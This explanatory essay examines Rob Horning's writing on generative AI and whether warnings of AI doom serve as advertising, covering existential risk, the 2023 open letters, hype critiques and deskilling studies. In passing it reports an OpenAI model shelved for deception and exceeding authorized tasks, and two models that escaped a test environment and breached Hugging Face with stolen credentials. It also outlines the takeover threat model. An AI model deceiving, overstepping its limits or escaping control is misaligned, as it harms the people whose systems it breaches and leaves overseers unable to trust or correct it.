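# Rob Horning on warnings of AI doom

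## Who Rob Horning is and which warnings are at issue

Rob Horning is a media and technology critic who writes the newsletter *Internal Exile*. *Vectoral Agents* (Markelj and Celis Bueno, 2025), a collection that includes one of his essays, describes it as an occasional newsletter about the social impact of AI. Since early 2023, Horning has written there and elsewhere about generative AI, which produces text, images or other media from patterns learned from large collections of data. During the same years, there was a series of doom warnings, or public claims that AI may cause human extinction or a catastrophe of similar scale. Some critics reply that these warnings help advertise AI, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Horning had long written about advertising and social media before he turned to AI, and the harms he describes are mostly to culture, work and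 ordinary conversation.

### Horning before generative AI

Horning had been writing about platforms for more than a decade when ChatGPT appeared. In January 2012 his column *Marginal Utility*, then at the culture site PopMatters, included "Facebook's False Frame of Reference" and "The Rise of the Data Self." The column later ran in The New Inquiry, where he was executive editor. He also edited Real Life, a magazine about technology and society.

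Horning's essays for The New Inquiry are about what platforms do to a person's sense of self. In "Social Media Is Not Self-Expression" (November 2014), he held that people who express themselves are internalizing social authority, though they believe they are letting out a true identity. In a passage from that essay reproduced on the bookmark page *Saved (Public Feed)*, he worried that the self a platform computes from someone's data does not match the self that person is trying to build with friends. He rejected the usual complaint that the online self is fake and the offline one real. In 2016 he wrote that Facebook's reaction buttons save users the trouble of having feelings, and that social media can offer a masochistic escape from the self. That December, in an essay on Peter Frase's book *Four Futures*, he argued that fascism flourishes on a sense of inevitability. His writing on AI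 returns to both the relief of giving up the self and the distrust of futures presented as settled.

Horning's way of arguing is easiest to see in a newsletter post about the supposed end of social media. Brian X. Chen of the New York Times had written that social media was becoming "less social", as posts from brands and influencers crowded out friends and family. Horning denies that it was ever better. He argues that the companies wanted growth and profit from the start and set out to turn social life into something people could consume. The story of decline therefore helps the companies, because it implies that they started with good intentions. Horning includes himself among the people who went along with the companies. He still wants Twitter to work for him, and he thinks people like being a product because it makes them feel safe and valued in a society organized around buying and selling.

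This is Horning's interpretation, and he mostly presents it that way. He draws on newspaper articles and on theorists such as Guy Debord, who described modern society as a "spectacle" in which images stand in for social life. He offers no data on why people joined the platforms, and says one can only speculate about how much of it was voluntary. He is not hostile to machines in general. In *Bot Feelings*, an introduction to a set of Real Life essays on bots, he suggested that thinking like a machine might be a way of thinking unselfishly.

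### Existential risk, longtermism and the safety framing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "existential risk" in a 2002 paper as any risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition includes a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone survived it, but excludes a plague that killed a billion people if civilization recovered. According to Burning Shore's *Existential* (2026), Bostrom was thinking of engineered plagues and autonomous weapons as well as AI.

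People have since used "existential" much more loosely than that paper does. Burning Shore cites a Guardian column about cosmetic surgery among Hollywood stars as an example. Bostrom's strict sense is more useful here, because the loose one would cover almost any deep worry about culture, including most of Horning's, and make it impossible to tell whether he and the people who fear extinction disagree.

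People who expect AI to cause extinction usually work within a safety framing, which treats the main problem of AI as keeping powerful systems under control and true to human aims. In the scenario they describe, which requires no malice, developers build a system that is more capable than people and whose aims differ from theirs. The system pursues those aims with resources that people need to live, and by then nobody can stop it. The magazine Arc quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most insistent of these writers: "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else."

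Longtermism is a separate idea, which Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines as the belief that the effects of our actions on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics. (TESCREAL is an acronym under which some critics group longtermism with six other outlooks, including effective altruism and the rationalist community that Yudkowsky founded.) Longtermists have a particular reason to fear extinction, because it would prevent all later generations from existing as well as kill the present one. If the future could hold trillions of people, even a tiny reduction in the risk looks enormously valuable.

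People can fear AI extinction without accepting longtermism. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1 percent chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting anyone not yet born. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make their case in these terms. As Arc summarizes their book, if anyone builds an intelligence greater than ours, you will die, and so will your children and grandchildren. Yudkowsky puts the odds at 99.5 percent and Soares above 95, and both want a worldwide, indefinite ban on frontier AI research. Those percentages express their confidence in an argument, since there is no record of past cases from which to calculate the odds. Rejecting longtermism doesn't refute the book, and a longtermist can think extinction by AI very unlikely and worry about pandemics instead.

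### The two statements of 2023

Two public statements made doom warnings familiar to people who had never heard of Bostrom. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit backed by Elon Musk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2023) quotes the letter's most alarming question: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) puts the number of signatures at more than 30,000.

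Besides raising the risk of extinction, the letter asks whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and untruth, and whether people should automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones. These questions about media and work are much closer to Horning's subjects than the question about losing control of civilization.

At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a far narrower statement, only one sentence long. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes the signatories as most of the major players in AI theory and development. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not call for a pause or any other specific measure, so executives could sign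 it and keep building AI, which is a large part of why critics began to ask what the signatures were for.

The essay *AI Risks* (October 2023) describes deep divisions behind the testimony and manifestos of the signatories and their allies. Some feared far-future dangers, some were alarmed by the chatbots and deepfakes already in use, and some had potential business revenue in mind.

In 2026 the warnings come both from campaigners who want to stop AI development and from companies developing it. Soares still warns of extinction, although the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy thinks most people stopped talking about the end of the world once they began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. In *Dear AI Companies*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport objects to the companies' own warnings, which he calls "doom trolling", and asks the laboratories to give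 them up.

### Truth, motive and effect

People easily confuse three questions about a doom warning: whether it is true, why someone makes it, and what effect it has. Each needs different evidence. Whether AI could kill everyone depends on what future systems will be able to do and whether anyone can control them. A chief executive's reasons for warning of it depend on what that executive believes and stands to gain. The warning's effect can be seen in what investors, legislators and customers do after hearing it, and may be one that nobody wanted.

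The motive behind a warning doesn't determine its effect or whether it is true. Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for a ban, yet a reader could finish their book convinced that AI shares are a bargain. A company could exaggerate the danger just to raise money and turn out to be right by accident.

Newport argues that if the companies believe their products might destroy humanity, they must stop at once and do all they can to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he writes, they are frightening millions of people for the benefit of a few shareholders. But a company might believe that the danger is real, that its rivals will go ahead regardless, and that it would do the work more carefully than they would. Newport dismisses this stance as a pretense of being "reluctant stewards", and perhaps it often is, but a person could sincerely hold it. The companies' beliefs also don't change how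 dangerous the systems are.

A company's motives bear on whether to believe its warning only when the evidence is inside the company and the public has to take its word. If the company has a reason to exaggerate, the public has a reason to doubt what it reports. There is less reason for doubt when people with nothing to sell reach the same conclusion by arguments that anyone can check.

The observation that doom warnings resemble religious prophecy needs similar care. *The AI Apocalypse*, from the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech program, describes a pattern common to most millenarian scenarios: a corrupt present, a prophetic warning, a time of trials, and a climax in which existential risk appears. The resemblance might explain why these stories grip people, but it can't show that any particular one is false, since a correct forecast of disaster would follow much the same pattern.

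Some critics of AI are uneasy about relying on the charge of hype, meaning talk that makes a product seem more powerful or important than the evidence shows. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* grants that there is plenty of hype, but counts "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits that leave critics badly equipped to understand what is going on when people are already losing their jobs to AI. Showing that a warning helps sales does not show anything about the AI itself.

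In *The reified mind*, a newsletter post probably from 2025, Rob Horning acknowledges the many worthy critics who study what AI systems can do. He then turns to an older Marxist tradition because, he argues, capital will put any technology to the same ultimate uses "regardless of whatever a particular technology can supposedly do". An extinction warning is a claim about what a technology can do, so a critic who sets capability aside may have a good deal to tell us about who profits from the warning and how it changes the people who hear it, but can't determine whether it is true.

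### What Horning has written about AI

Reletter's *Internal exile* page, an entry in a directory of newsletters, counts 359 issues. The pieces by Horning that matter most for doom warnings are these, roughly in order of date:

- "Paralogisms of AI", a newsletter post of early 2023. Horning starts from a deleted tweet in which the reporter Benj Edwards called Bing's chatbot "a cultural atom bomb primed to explode".
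- "Doom loopism", a newsletter post about generative AI, large companies and the fear of cultural decline. It was out by 11 March 2023, when Carrigan (2023), in *An accelerationist response to generative AI*, quoted it.
- *Reciprocal human investment* (2024), an essay of 7 February 2024 in the Australian magazine Overland, about automated text and the weakening of people's ability to communicate.
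- A newsletter post of about September 2024 that responds to articles in The Verge. Carrigan (2024), in *The cultural politics of AI and the impasse of atomisation*, quotes Horning there on technology companies isolating people until they can no longer form groups on their own terms.
- "AI Agents and Post-consumerist Subjectivity", Horning's 2025 essay in the collection that Markelj and Celis Bueno edited. Its subject is television advertising for AI.
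- *The reified mind*, on generated language as a commodity.
- "There are too many waterfalls here", a later newsletter post, in whose opening lines Horning calls AI-generated "slop" videos advertisements for AI companies.

The Overland essay, the 2025 essay and *The reified mind* are about culture, media and consumer life, and Horning does not discuss human extinction in any of them. His two posts of early 2023 are also about culture. Edwards's bomb, mentioned in one, is a cultural bomb, and Carrigan's "doom loop", mentioned in the other, is a cultural trap that many people feel generative AI will lock them into. "Doom loopism" came out before the Future of Life Institute's letter and more than two months before the Center for AI Safety's sentence, so Horning cannot have been answering either of them. That March he was doubting the prophecy that AI would wreck culture, and anyone who wants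 to use his doubts against warnings of extinction needs to argue that they apply.

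## Doom warnings as advertising for AI

Horning opens "Paralogisms of AI" with Benj Edwards's tweet about a cultural atom bomb. Edwards was responding to reports in early 2023 that the new chatbot in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was making up information about its chats with other users. A paralogism is a piece of faulty reasoning, and the tweet arguably contains one, because it describes a malfunction as explosive force. A search tool that invents things can do damage when people trust it, but that danger differs from the danger of overwhelming power.

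Horning's complaint about chatbots is more modest. In a sentence that a reader quotes in a comment under the post, he writes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "indulge users in the idea that negotiating different points of view" is unnecessary, or that mathematics can settle the conflict. They make it seem that people could do without politics. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether their town should build on its park gets a balanced answer within seconds, without having to talk to a neighbor who disagrees. A mediocre chatbot could do about as much of this harm as a brilliant one if people found it convenient, so Horning can make the criticism without claiming that AI is very powerful.

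### Scale and the doom loop

The doom in "Doom loopism" is cultural stagnation, not human extinction. In the usual version of this fear, companies train models on existing culture, the models' imitations fill the web, and companies train the next models on those imitations.

In the passage that Carrigan quotes, Horning answers that the term AI "is really more of a reference to scale" than to a technology. In his view, generative models rest on the data and computing power that very rich firms had acquired, not on new inventions for displacing human beings. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly considers ChatGPT less a break in the history of AI than a reinforcement of a "bigger-is-better paradigm".

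This was mostly fair in early 2023. The basic design of the models dated from 2017, and much of the later progress had come from making them larger. But Horning's suggestion that there was little new in them has not held up. In Anthropic's "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so firms still need a great deal of it to find better algorithms. Horning's point about who can afford to build these systems has therefore held up.

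He also saw a possible benefit in generative AI, which might "heighten the contradictions in our current media environment" by showing that for-profit media companies are incompatible with ideals of free speech and open dialogue. A platform that earns money from attention has little reason to care whether a person or a machine wrote a post, as long as someone looks at it. Once machine-written posts are easy to produce and everywhere, users might see that the platform was never very interested in their conversation. Horning thought this could expose weak points in how media circulate and "require that they be addressed".

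Carrigan, a sociologist, agrees that people overstate cultural disintegration but doesn't want to dismiss it. He argues that the political struggle over circulation Horning hopes for will have to happen inside the disintegrating culture, and he compares this to how reactionary movements after QAnon have changed the conditions for politics outside parliaments. This seems right to me, or at least it identifies what is missing from Horning's hope. People can see a contradiction clearly and still lack any organization to act on it, particularly if the same media have scattered them.

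### The hype argument

If "AI" is largely a name for what rich companies can do with their computers, then people who describe it as a force that will wreck civilization are paying those companies a compliment. Horning stops short of this in the lines Carrigan quotes. Other critics did not. In the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), published within days of that spring's open letter calling for a pause, the columnist Brian Merchant argued that the startups selling AI want people to be afraid of it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

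1. Anyone who warns that AI could destroy humanity assumes that AI is, or soon will be, extremely powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay for power.
3. So the warning can help the companies that sell AI.

That conclusion is modest because it concerns only a warning's effect. Critics often add that companies issue the warnings to sell AI, or that the power the warnings describe is imaginary.

The argument is older than ChatGPT. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, by the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, traces it to Joseph Bernstein's writing on Facebook and disinformation. Bernstein pointed out that people who blamed Facebook for Brexit and Donald Trump's election were supporting its sales pitch, because an advertiser would love "a machine that can persuade anyone of anything". The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow calls this machine a "mind-control ray". Belshaw's *Criti-hype,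 a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects Doctorow's point to "criti-hype", a word the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product but presents the product as monstrous instead of miraculous. Weiss-Blatt gives an example from the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, in which Tristan Harris said that designers' choices would cause two billion people to have thoughts they didn't intend to have. Vinsel objected that Harris had offered no evidence that designers can do this.

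Vinsel was faulting critics, who may intensely dislike the companies and not realize they are helping them. Merchant and Weiss-Blatt applied the idea to sellers. Weiss-Blatt's main example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had said that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". Merchant argued that a company selling "fearsome power" need not worry about scaring off customers. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the charge to everyone who gives such warnings. In their book *The AI Con*, as the design magazine Eye summarizes it, they argue that "doomers" add to the hype by exaggerating the industry's importance.

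Neither premise comes from Horning. He comes closest when he calls AI-generated slop videos advertisements for AI companies, but that claim is about the products, not the warnings. It would be a mistake to quote him as saying that doom warnings are marketing, although his point about scale somewhat supports those who do say it.

### Whether fear sells

The first premise is true of warnings about extinction, but the power they describe usually belongs to a system that nobody can buy yet. In a tweet quoted by Weiss-Blatt, Altman conceded that "current-generation AI tools aren't very scary" but said that scary ones might not be far off. Customers comparing chatbots in 2023 learned from this that the ones on sale were fairly tame. The argument works better for investors, who were paying for the profits of later years and so had more reason to be excited by the prospect of more powerful systems.

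Some alarming claims about AI don't assume that it is very powerful, and these would probably make poor advertising. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, but he still expects them to do serious harm because their behavior is unpredictable and companies connect them to powerful tools. He compares giving such an agent hacking tools to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog.

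The second premise needs a qualification. A warning of extinction says that AI will be extremely capable and that nobody will be able to control it, so it works as an advertisement only if the audience believes the first claim and ignores the second. Doctorow, in a speech that Willison (2025) quotes, describes the promise AI companies make to investors: an AI will do your job, your boss will fire you, and the boss will keep half of your salary and pay the other half to the AI company. That boss is paying for a system that does the work and follows instructions. The claim that AI will be extremely capable might attract a buyer, but no sane employer would install a system that nobody could control.

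Doom warnings may advertise AI even to people who don't believe them. *Notes on "Notes on Hype"*, published in Horning's former magazine, The New Inquiry, responds to an article by the media scholar Powers (2012) and argues that hype "presumes that no one completely buys into it". Hype flatters people for being too clever to fall for it, while making them feel they should learn about what is being hyped so they can explain their doubts. A manager who thinks extinction by AI is nonsense might still conclude from the attention it gets that the company should have an AI strategy.

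This is a clever account of how a warning could sell something to people who don't believe it. But it counts both belief and disbelief as success, so it is hard to say what would refute it. One could test it by showing two groups of purchasing managers the same product description, adding an extinction warning from the chief executive for only one group, and asking what each group would pay. None of these critics offers such a result. They show that a warning could help a seller, and they cite Altman's remarks as cases where it may have.

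The warnings don't seem to have made AI popular with the general public. Conti (2026) says in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* that American attitudes to AI mostly range "from ambivalence to horror", and reports that some observers blame industry leaders for bad public relations. People who dislike AI can still feel obliged to use it, and investors can buy shares in something the public hates. But hostile voters elect legislators who may regulate the industry, and that risk counts against whatever the companies gain from looking powerful.

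The companies selling AI don't agree that fear is good for business, either. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the rhetoric of AI doomers "dangerous and unethical", a remark Weiss-Blatt quotes approvingly. Meta was spending heavily on AI and would have benefited as much as OpenAI if people believed AI was all-powerful. LeCun was either rejecting publicity that would have helped Meta or thought the warnings did the industry more harm than good.

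### Warnings that cost something

Many of the people who warn of AI doom have no AI to sell, and the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would destroy the market for it. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety reported that 50,000 people, including leading AI scientists, had signed a letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence.

Weiss-Blatt's reply is that for people like Yudkowsky the panic itself is the product, since it brings them income and attention. That is a reason to examine their evidence closely, but not to think they are advertising OpenAI. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* suggests a more plausible connection, that the doomers may have reached their conclusions in good faith while others with different intentions exploit them. Elon Musk is harder to classify. According to Weiss-Blatt, his foundation supplied 3.5 million of the 4 million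 euros in the Future of Life Institute's 2021 budget. Musk signed the institute's letter asking for a pause and founded his own AI company within months. New Lines Magazine noted that such warnings kept him in the news as a futurist guru, and added that he might believe them.

Employees of the AI companies have their own mixture of interests. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow down automated AI development. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* reports that the signers included cofounders of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they particularly feared AI that speeds up its own development until nobody can understand or control the results. By August the letter had 1,376 signatures, and Deseret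 News (2026) reports that at least a quarter were anonymous. Anonymous signers get no fame from the letter and have presumably considered how their employers would react.

On the other hand, the letter asked for little that would immediately hurt AI companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. A company could welcome that request without slowing its model releases.

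OpenAI did give something up in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

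I doubt that holding the model back was publicity, though a critic could point out that "too dangerous to release" is an old boast. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions sounds more defective than powerful. But the episode is also limited evidence of sincerity. Businesses don't want to pay for an agent that lies to them, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back even if nobody there worried about extinction. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Unlike a signature on a letter, the delay shows that safety testing can stop a product launch at OpenAI.

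### How much of the power is real

Critics who call the warnings hype usually mean that the power is inflated as well as that it sells. In May 2026 Bender described the companies' alarms as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", in a BBC article that Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes. Techdirt's *If You’re Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* likewise holds that doom talk from wealthy insiders often misrepresents what language models can do. (Both also say that it draws attention away from other harms, which is a separate charge.)

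This has become much harder to maintain. In 2023 New Lines could compare a chatbot with a phone's autocorrect, though only to say that neither was conscious. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), so nobody has to take Anthropic's word for it. The July incident that preceded the employees' letter was less welcome evidence of what AI can do. Fortune reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, found a previously unknown vulnerability that got them onto the open internet, and used stolen credentials to breach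 the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

"AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) roughly measures the hype by comparing 18 months of forecasts about AI with what happened. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and the public and professional forecasters had been the furthest off. Somebody who believed the company leaders would therefore have predicted events better than somebody who dismissed everything they said as salesmanship.

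The results are weaker for ordinary work, where no computer checks each step. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any of them. In "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026), MIT Sloan described a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. The increase in releases should matter more to an investor who believes Doctorow's story about replacing workers.

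Some people on the left have come to think AI is more capable than they once believed, but still distrust the companies. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) accepts that there is an AI bubble and that nobody should take the laboratories' claims at face value. But he argues that skepticism about what AI can do has distorted the left's analysis, and that current development leads to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. This criticism applies less to Horning than to Bender, because Horning's complaint about chatbots and politics never depended on AI being weak.

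The results of 2026 undermine the inference that a claim about AI's power is false because it helps the seller. They don't make extinction likely, since a proof about prime numbers isn't evidence about a system's aims.

### A test on Anthropic's share prospectus

The critics above mostly had interviews, tweets and open letters in mind. This report, rather than Horning or Merchant, applies their argument to a securities filing. That is a harder test, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a filing, so lawyers check it more carefully than a chief executive's tweet. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a US company files with the regulator before selling shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic said it had met one of the thresholds in its own safety policy, concerning AI that accelerates AI progress.

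Both premises clearly hold here, which makes this warning a strong candidate for one that also works as an advertisement. The threshold exists because such acceleration could be dangerous, and it is close to what the employees had warned about in July. The acceleration is also very good news for shareholders, since a company that can use its product to improve the product may pull ahead of its rivals, and Anthropic was addressing investors directly.

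Under the policy, the threshold applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This gives a suspicious reader some reason for doubt, because nobody can check the expectation until after the shares have been sold.

But five days earlier, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, had published its "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" after getting access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This doesn't mean that research as a whole was going twice as fast, and METR's measure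 may not match the one in Anthropic's policy. Still, METR found a good deal of acceleration already under way, while the company told investors that it was relying on the future.

METR also judged that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in a risk report that August. The hype argument gives no reason to expect an understatement. It may have been an honest mistake. A company may also have reason to sound powerful to investors and manageable to its safety reviewers, in which case one would need to know a document's audience before guessing whether it overstates or understates.

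The assessment's one large weakness is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but it also makes the company's secrets sound valuable. Investors and everyone else have to rely on METR's account of what the redacted evidence showed.

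## Present harms against future catastrophe

Critics who call doom warnings advertising often add that the warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing. Horning makes a related complaint in his Overland essay *Reciprocal human investment*, but he is responding to people who fear a flood of machine-written text, not extinction. He thinks what they fear has largely happened already.

### The Overland essay

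Since ChatGPT appeared, people have predicted that automated text would make inboxes, social media, shopping sites and search engines useless. Horning replies that this assumes the gatekeepers of those places used to work for their users, whereas in fact they worked for advertisers. Like advertising, AI filler interrupts people and can't be trusted, so the places most exposed to it are those that advertising and other junk have already taken over. He suggests that ordinary advertising might come to seem charmingly handmade by comparison.

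An already bad internet can still get worse, though. In May 2026 Willison (2026) recommended an angry essay by the journalist Jason Koebler, who finds AI writing almost impossible to avoid online and exhausting to filter out. Koebler describes a "Zombie Internet" where people using AI talk to people who aren't, and he thinks AI prose is starting to distort how people write without it. This is one reader's experience, but it points to a problem that advertising mostly didn't cause. People can usually recognize an advertisement, but they may have to work out whether a colleague wrote the email they are answering.

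Horning next discusses a New Republic article by Lincoln Michel, who had watched a Google video in which AI summarized someone's unread emails and wrote the replies. Michel imagined this spreading until AI reviewed AI-written novels that nobody bought. Horning admits that his first reaction is indifference, since no one will make him read any of it. But he is bothered by the picture of communication as a chore that anyone or anything could do, and that only needs to be done faster. He thinks people had this attitude well before ChatGPT, and that generative AI has helped them pretend that automated communication "remains a future threat rather than an ordinary aspect of contemporary life".

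Horning's example is Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. In 2018 Google boasted that it was saving people a billion characters of typing each week, enough to fill 1,000 copies of *The Lord of the Rings*. Horning calls the statistic bizarre because it treats imaginative writing as typing and implies that effort saved on one document can go into a more rewarding one. Someone who accepts a suggested "Thanks, I'll take a look" probably just gets to the next email sooner.

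Horning concludes that automation doesn't free people for meaningful tasks but "deskills the tasks they are required to perform". He cites an exposé by the journalist Josh Dzieza about pieceworkers who click yes or no on scraps of text to train AI systems. Horning's conclusion is too strong as a rule about all automation, since a calculator does an accountant's adding but leaves the accountant to judge the accounts. It is more convincing as a claim about employers, because a manager can ask for twice as many replies if each takes half as long to write.

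A task can also stop requiring skill without the worker becoming less skilled. A novelist who spends the day clicking yes and no can still write novels, at least for a while. Horning expects the ability to write to decline too, and eventually the desire, so that communicating will seem harder than it did before the tools arrived.

The essay's title comes from its last step. Horning holds that "realness" in communication depends on "reciprocal human investment", meaning that both sides have to put something in. A clumsy letter of condolence is valuable partly because a friend struggled to write it. A chatbot might produce a better letter, but Horning says that neither it nor the company it speaks for can return the effort. One person can't repair the loss by being extremely sincere. He regards the longing for some purer form of communication as a fantasy that generated text encourages.

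Horning expected people to be unable to get away from chatbots, rather than to become too attached to them. His later writing gives more weight to their appeal. In the opening of one post listed by Reletter, he suggests that looking for information may have become an alibi for "risk-free simulated sociality". This later view fits better with Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, a study of chatbot companionship based on diaries, interviews and focus groups. Its participants know that the chatbot isn't real and that their feelings are. Some would prefer a friend or a mental health professional but don't feel they can reach either, so for them the chatbot isn't replacing an existing mutual relationship.

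Horning criticizes others for treating automated communication as something in the future, yet much of his own essay is in the future tense. He writes that the skills needed to talk with others, or even with oneself, "will presumably erode". This forecast needs evidence as much as Michel's does.

### Whose aims

In "Paralogisms of AI", Horning complains that chatbots make politics seem unnecessary for dealing with conflicts of interest as well as differences of opinion. In a passage a reader quotes back to him, "different sets of conflicting interests" come to look as if they could be "resolved statistically or mathematically". A landlord who wants a higher rent and a tenant who wants a lower one are not making rival estimates of the correct rent. The average of their figures might be a compromise, but only if both accept it or somebody has the power to impose it.

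*The reified mind* helps explain why a chatbot's answer might seem to settle a dispute. Horning draws on the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács, who wrote that under capitalism a relation between people takes on a "phantom objectivity", as if it were a thing with laws of its own. Rent, for example, can look like a fact about the market instead of something one person charges another. Horning thinks language models do this to language. Their text seems to come from no one in particular, with no intentions behind it, so a reader may easily assume it is neutral.

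This matters because people who frame AI risk as a safety problem often speak of human aims as if everyone shared them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, defines alignment as the challenge of getting AI systems to "reliably pursue human values and interests". But a system that sets rents can't fully pursue both the landlord's interests and the tenant's. Developers also often train chatbots on how people rate the chatbots' answers, and where the raters disagree, training toward the average hides the disagreement. These examples go beyond what Horning wrote, though they follow naturally from it.

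The wording does little harm when the subject is extinction itself, because the landlord and the tenant both want to live. Even so, agreement isn't complete. The journalist Garrison Lovely opens Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) with Google's cofounder Larry Page, who reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", and the AI pioneer Richard Sutton, who said "we should not resist succession". Few people think this way, but far more would disagree about how much risk to accept. Someone dying of an incurable disease might gamble on powerful AI finding a treatment, while the parents next door would refuse. An estimate of the odds can inform that argument, but it can't settle whose preference should win.

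No text has come to light in which Horning discusses longtermism or AI safety by name. (A dismissive remark about AI "safety" under *The reified mind* is a reader's.)

### Evidence on skill and company

The best-known evidence that AI can deskill its users comes from medicine. In "Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy" (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the centers in those months. Still, a drop of six percentage points within three months is worrying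 in a task that experienced doctors perform constantly.

In "How AI Impacts Skill Formation" (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who just had it write the code, so the loss in learning depends partly on how people use the tool.

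Neither study is about ordinary writing, which is Horning's subject. "Your Brain on ChatGPT" (2025) comes closer. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, against 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. People unsurprisingly don't remember sentences they didn't compose, but the result suggests that they had put little of themselves into the essay, which is close to what Horning means by investment. It doesn't show that they had become worse writers. A later session in which ChatGPT users wrote unaided could have shown this, but only nine took part.

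The largest experiment of 2025 on chatbots and social life was a four-week study of 981 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. Fang and colleagues report in "How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use" that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialized less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one made people lonelier.

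In *The reified mind* Horning also calls the chatbot an "ideological training module". His worry in that passage is that chatbots make human conversation seem outmoded, not that they covertly persuade their users. A chatbot can argue with its user about a policy, but it doesn't have to live under the policy, and the user never has to concede anything to it, as they might to reach a deal with a landlord.

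### Whether doom warnings distract

Critics who call AI warnings a distraction usually mean warnings of extinction. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute went further in an interview with Lovely. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, she considers talk of existential risk a play to "take all the air out of the room" and prevent meaningful action now.

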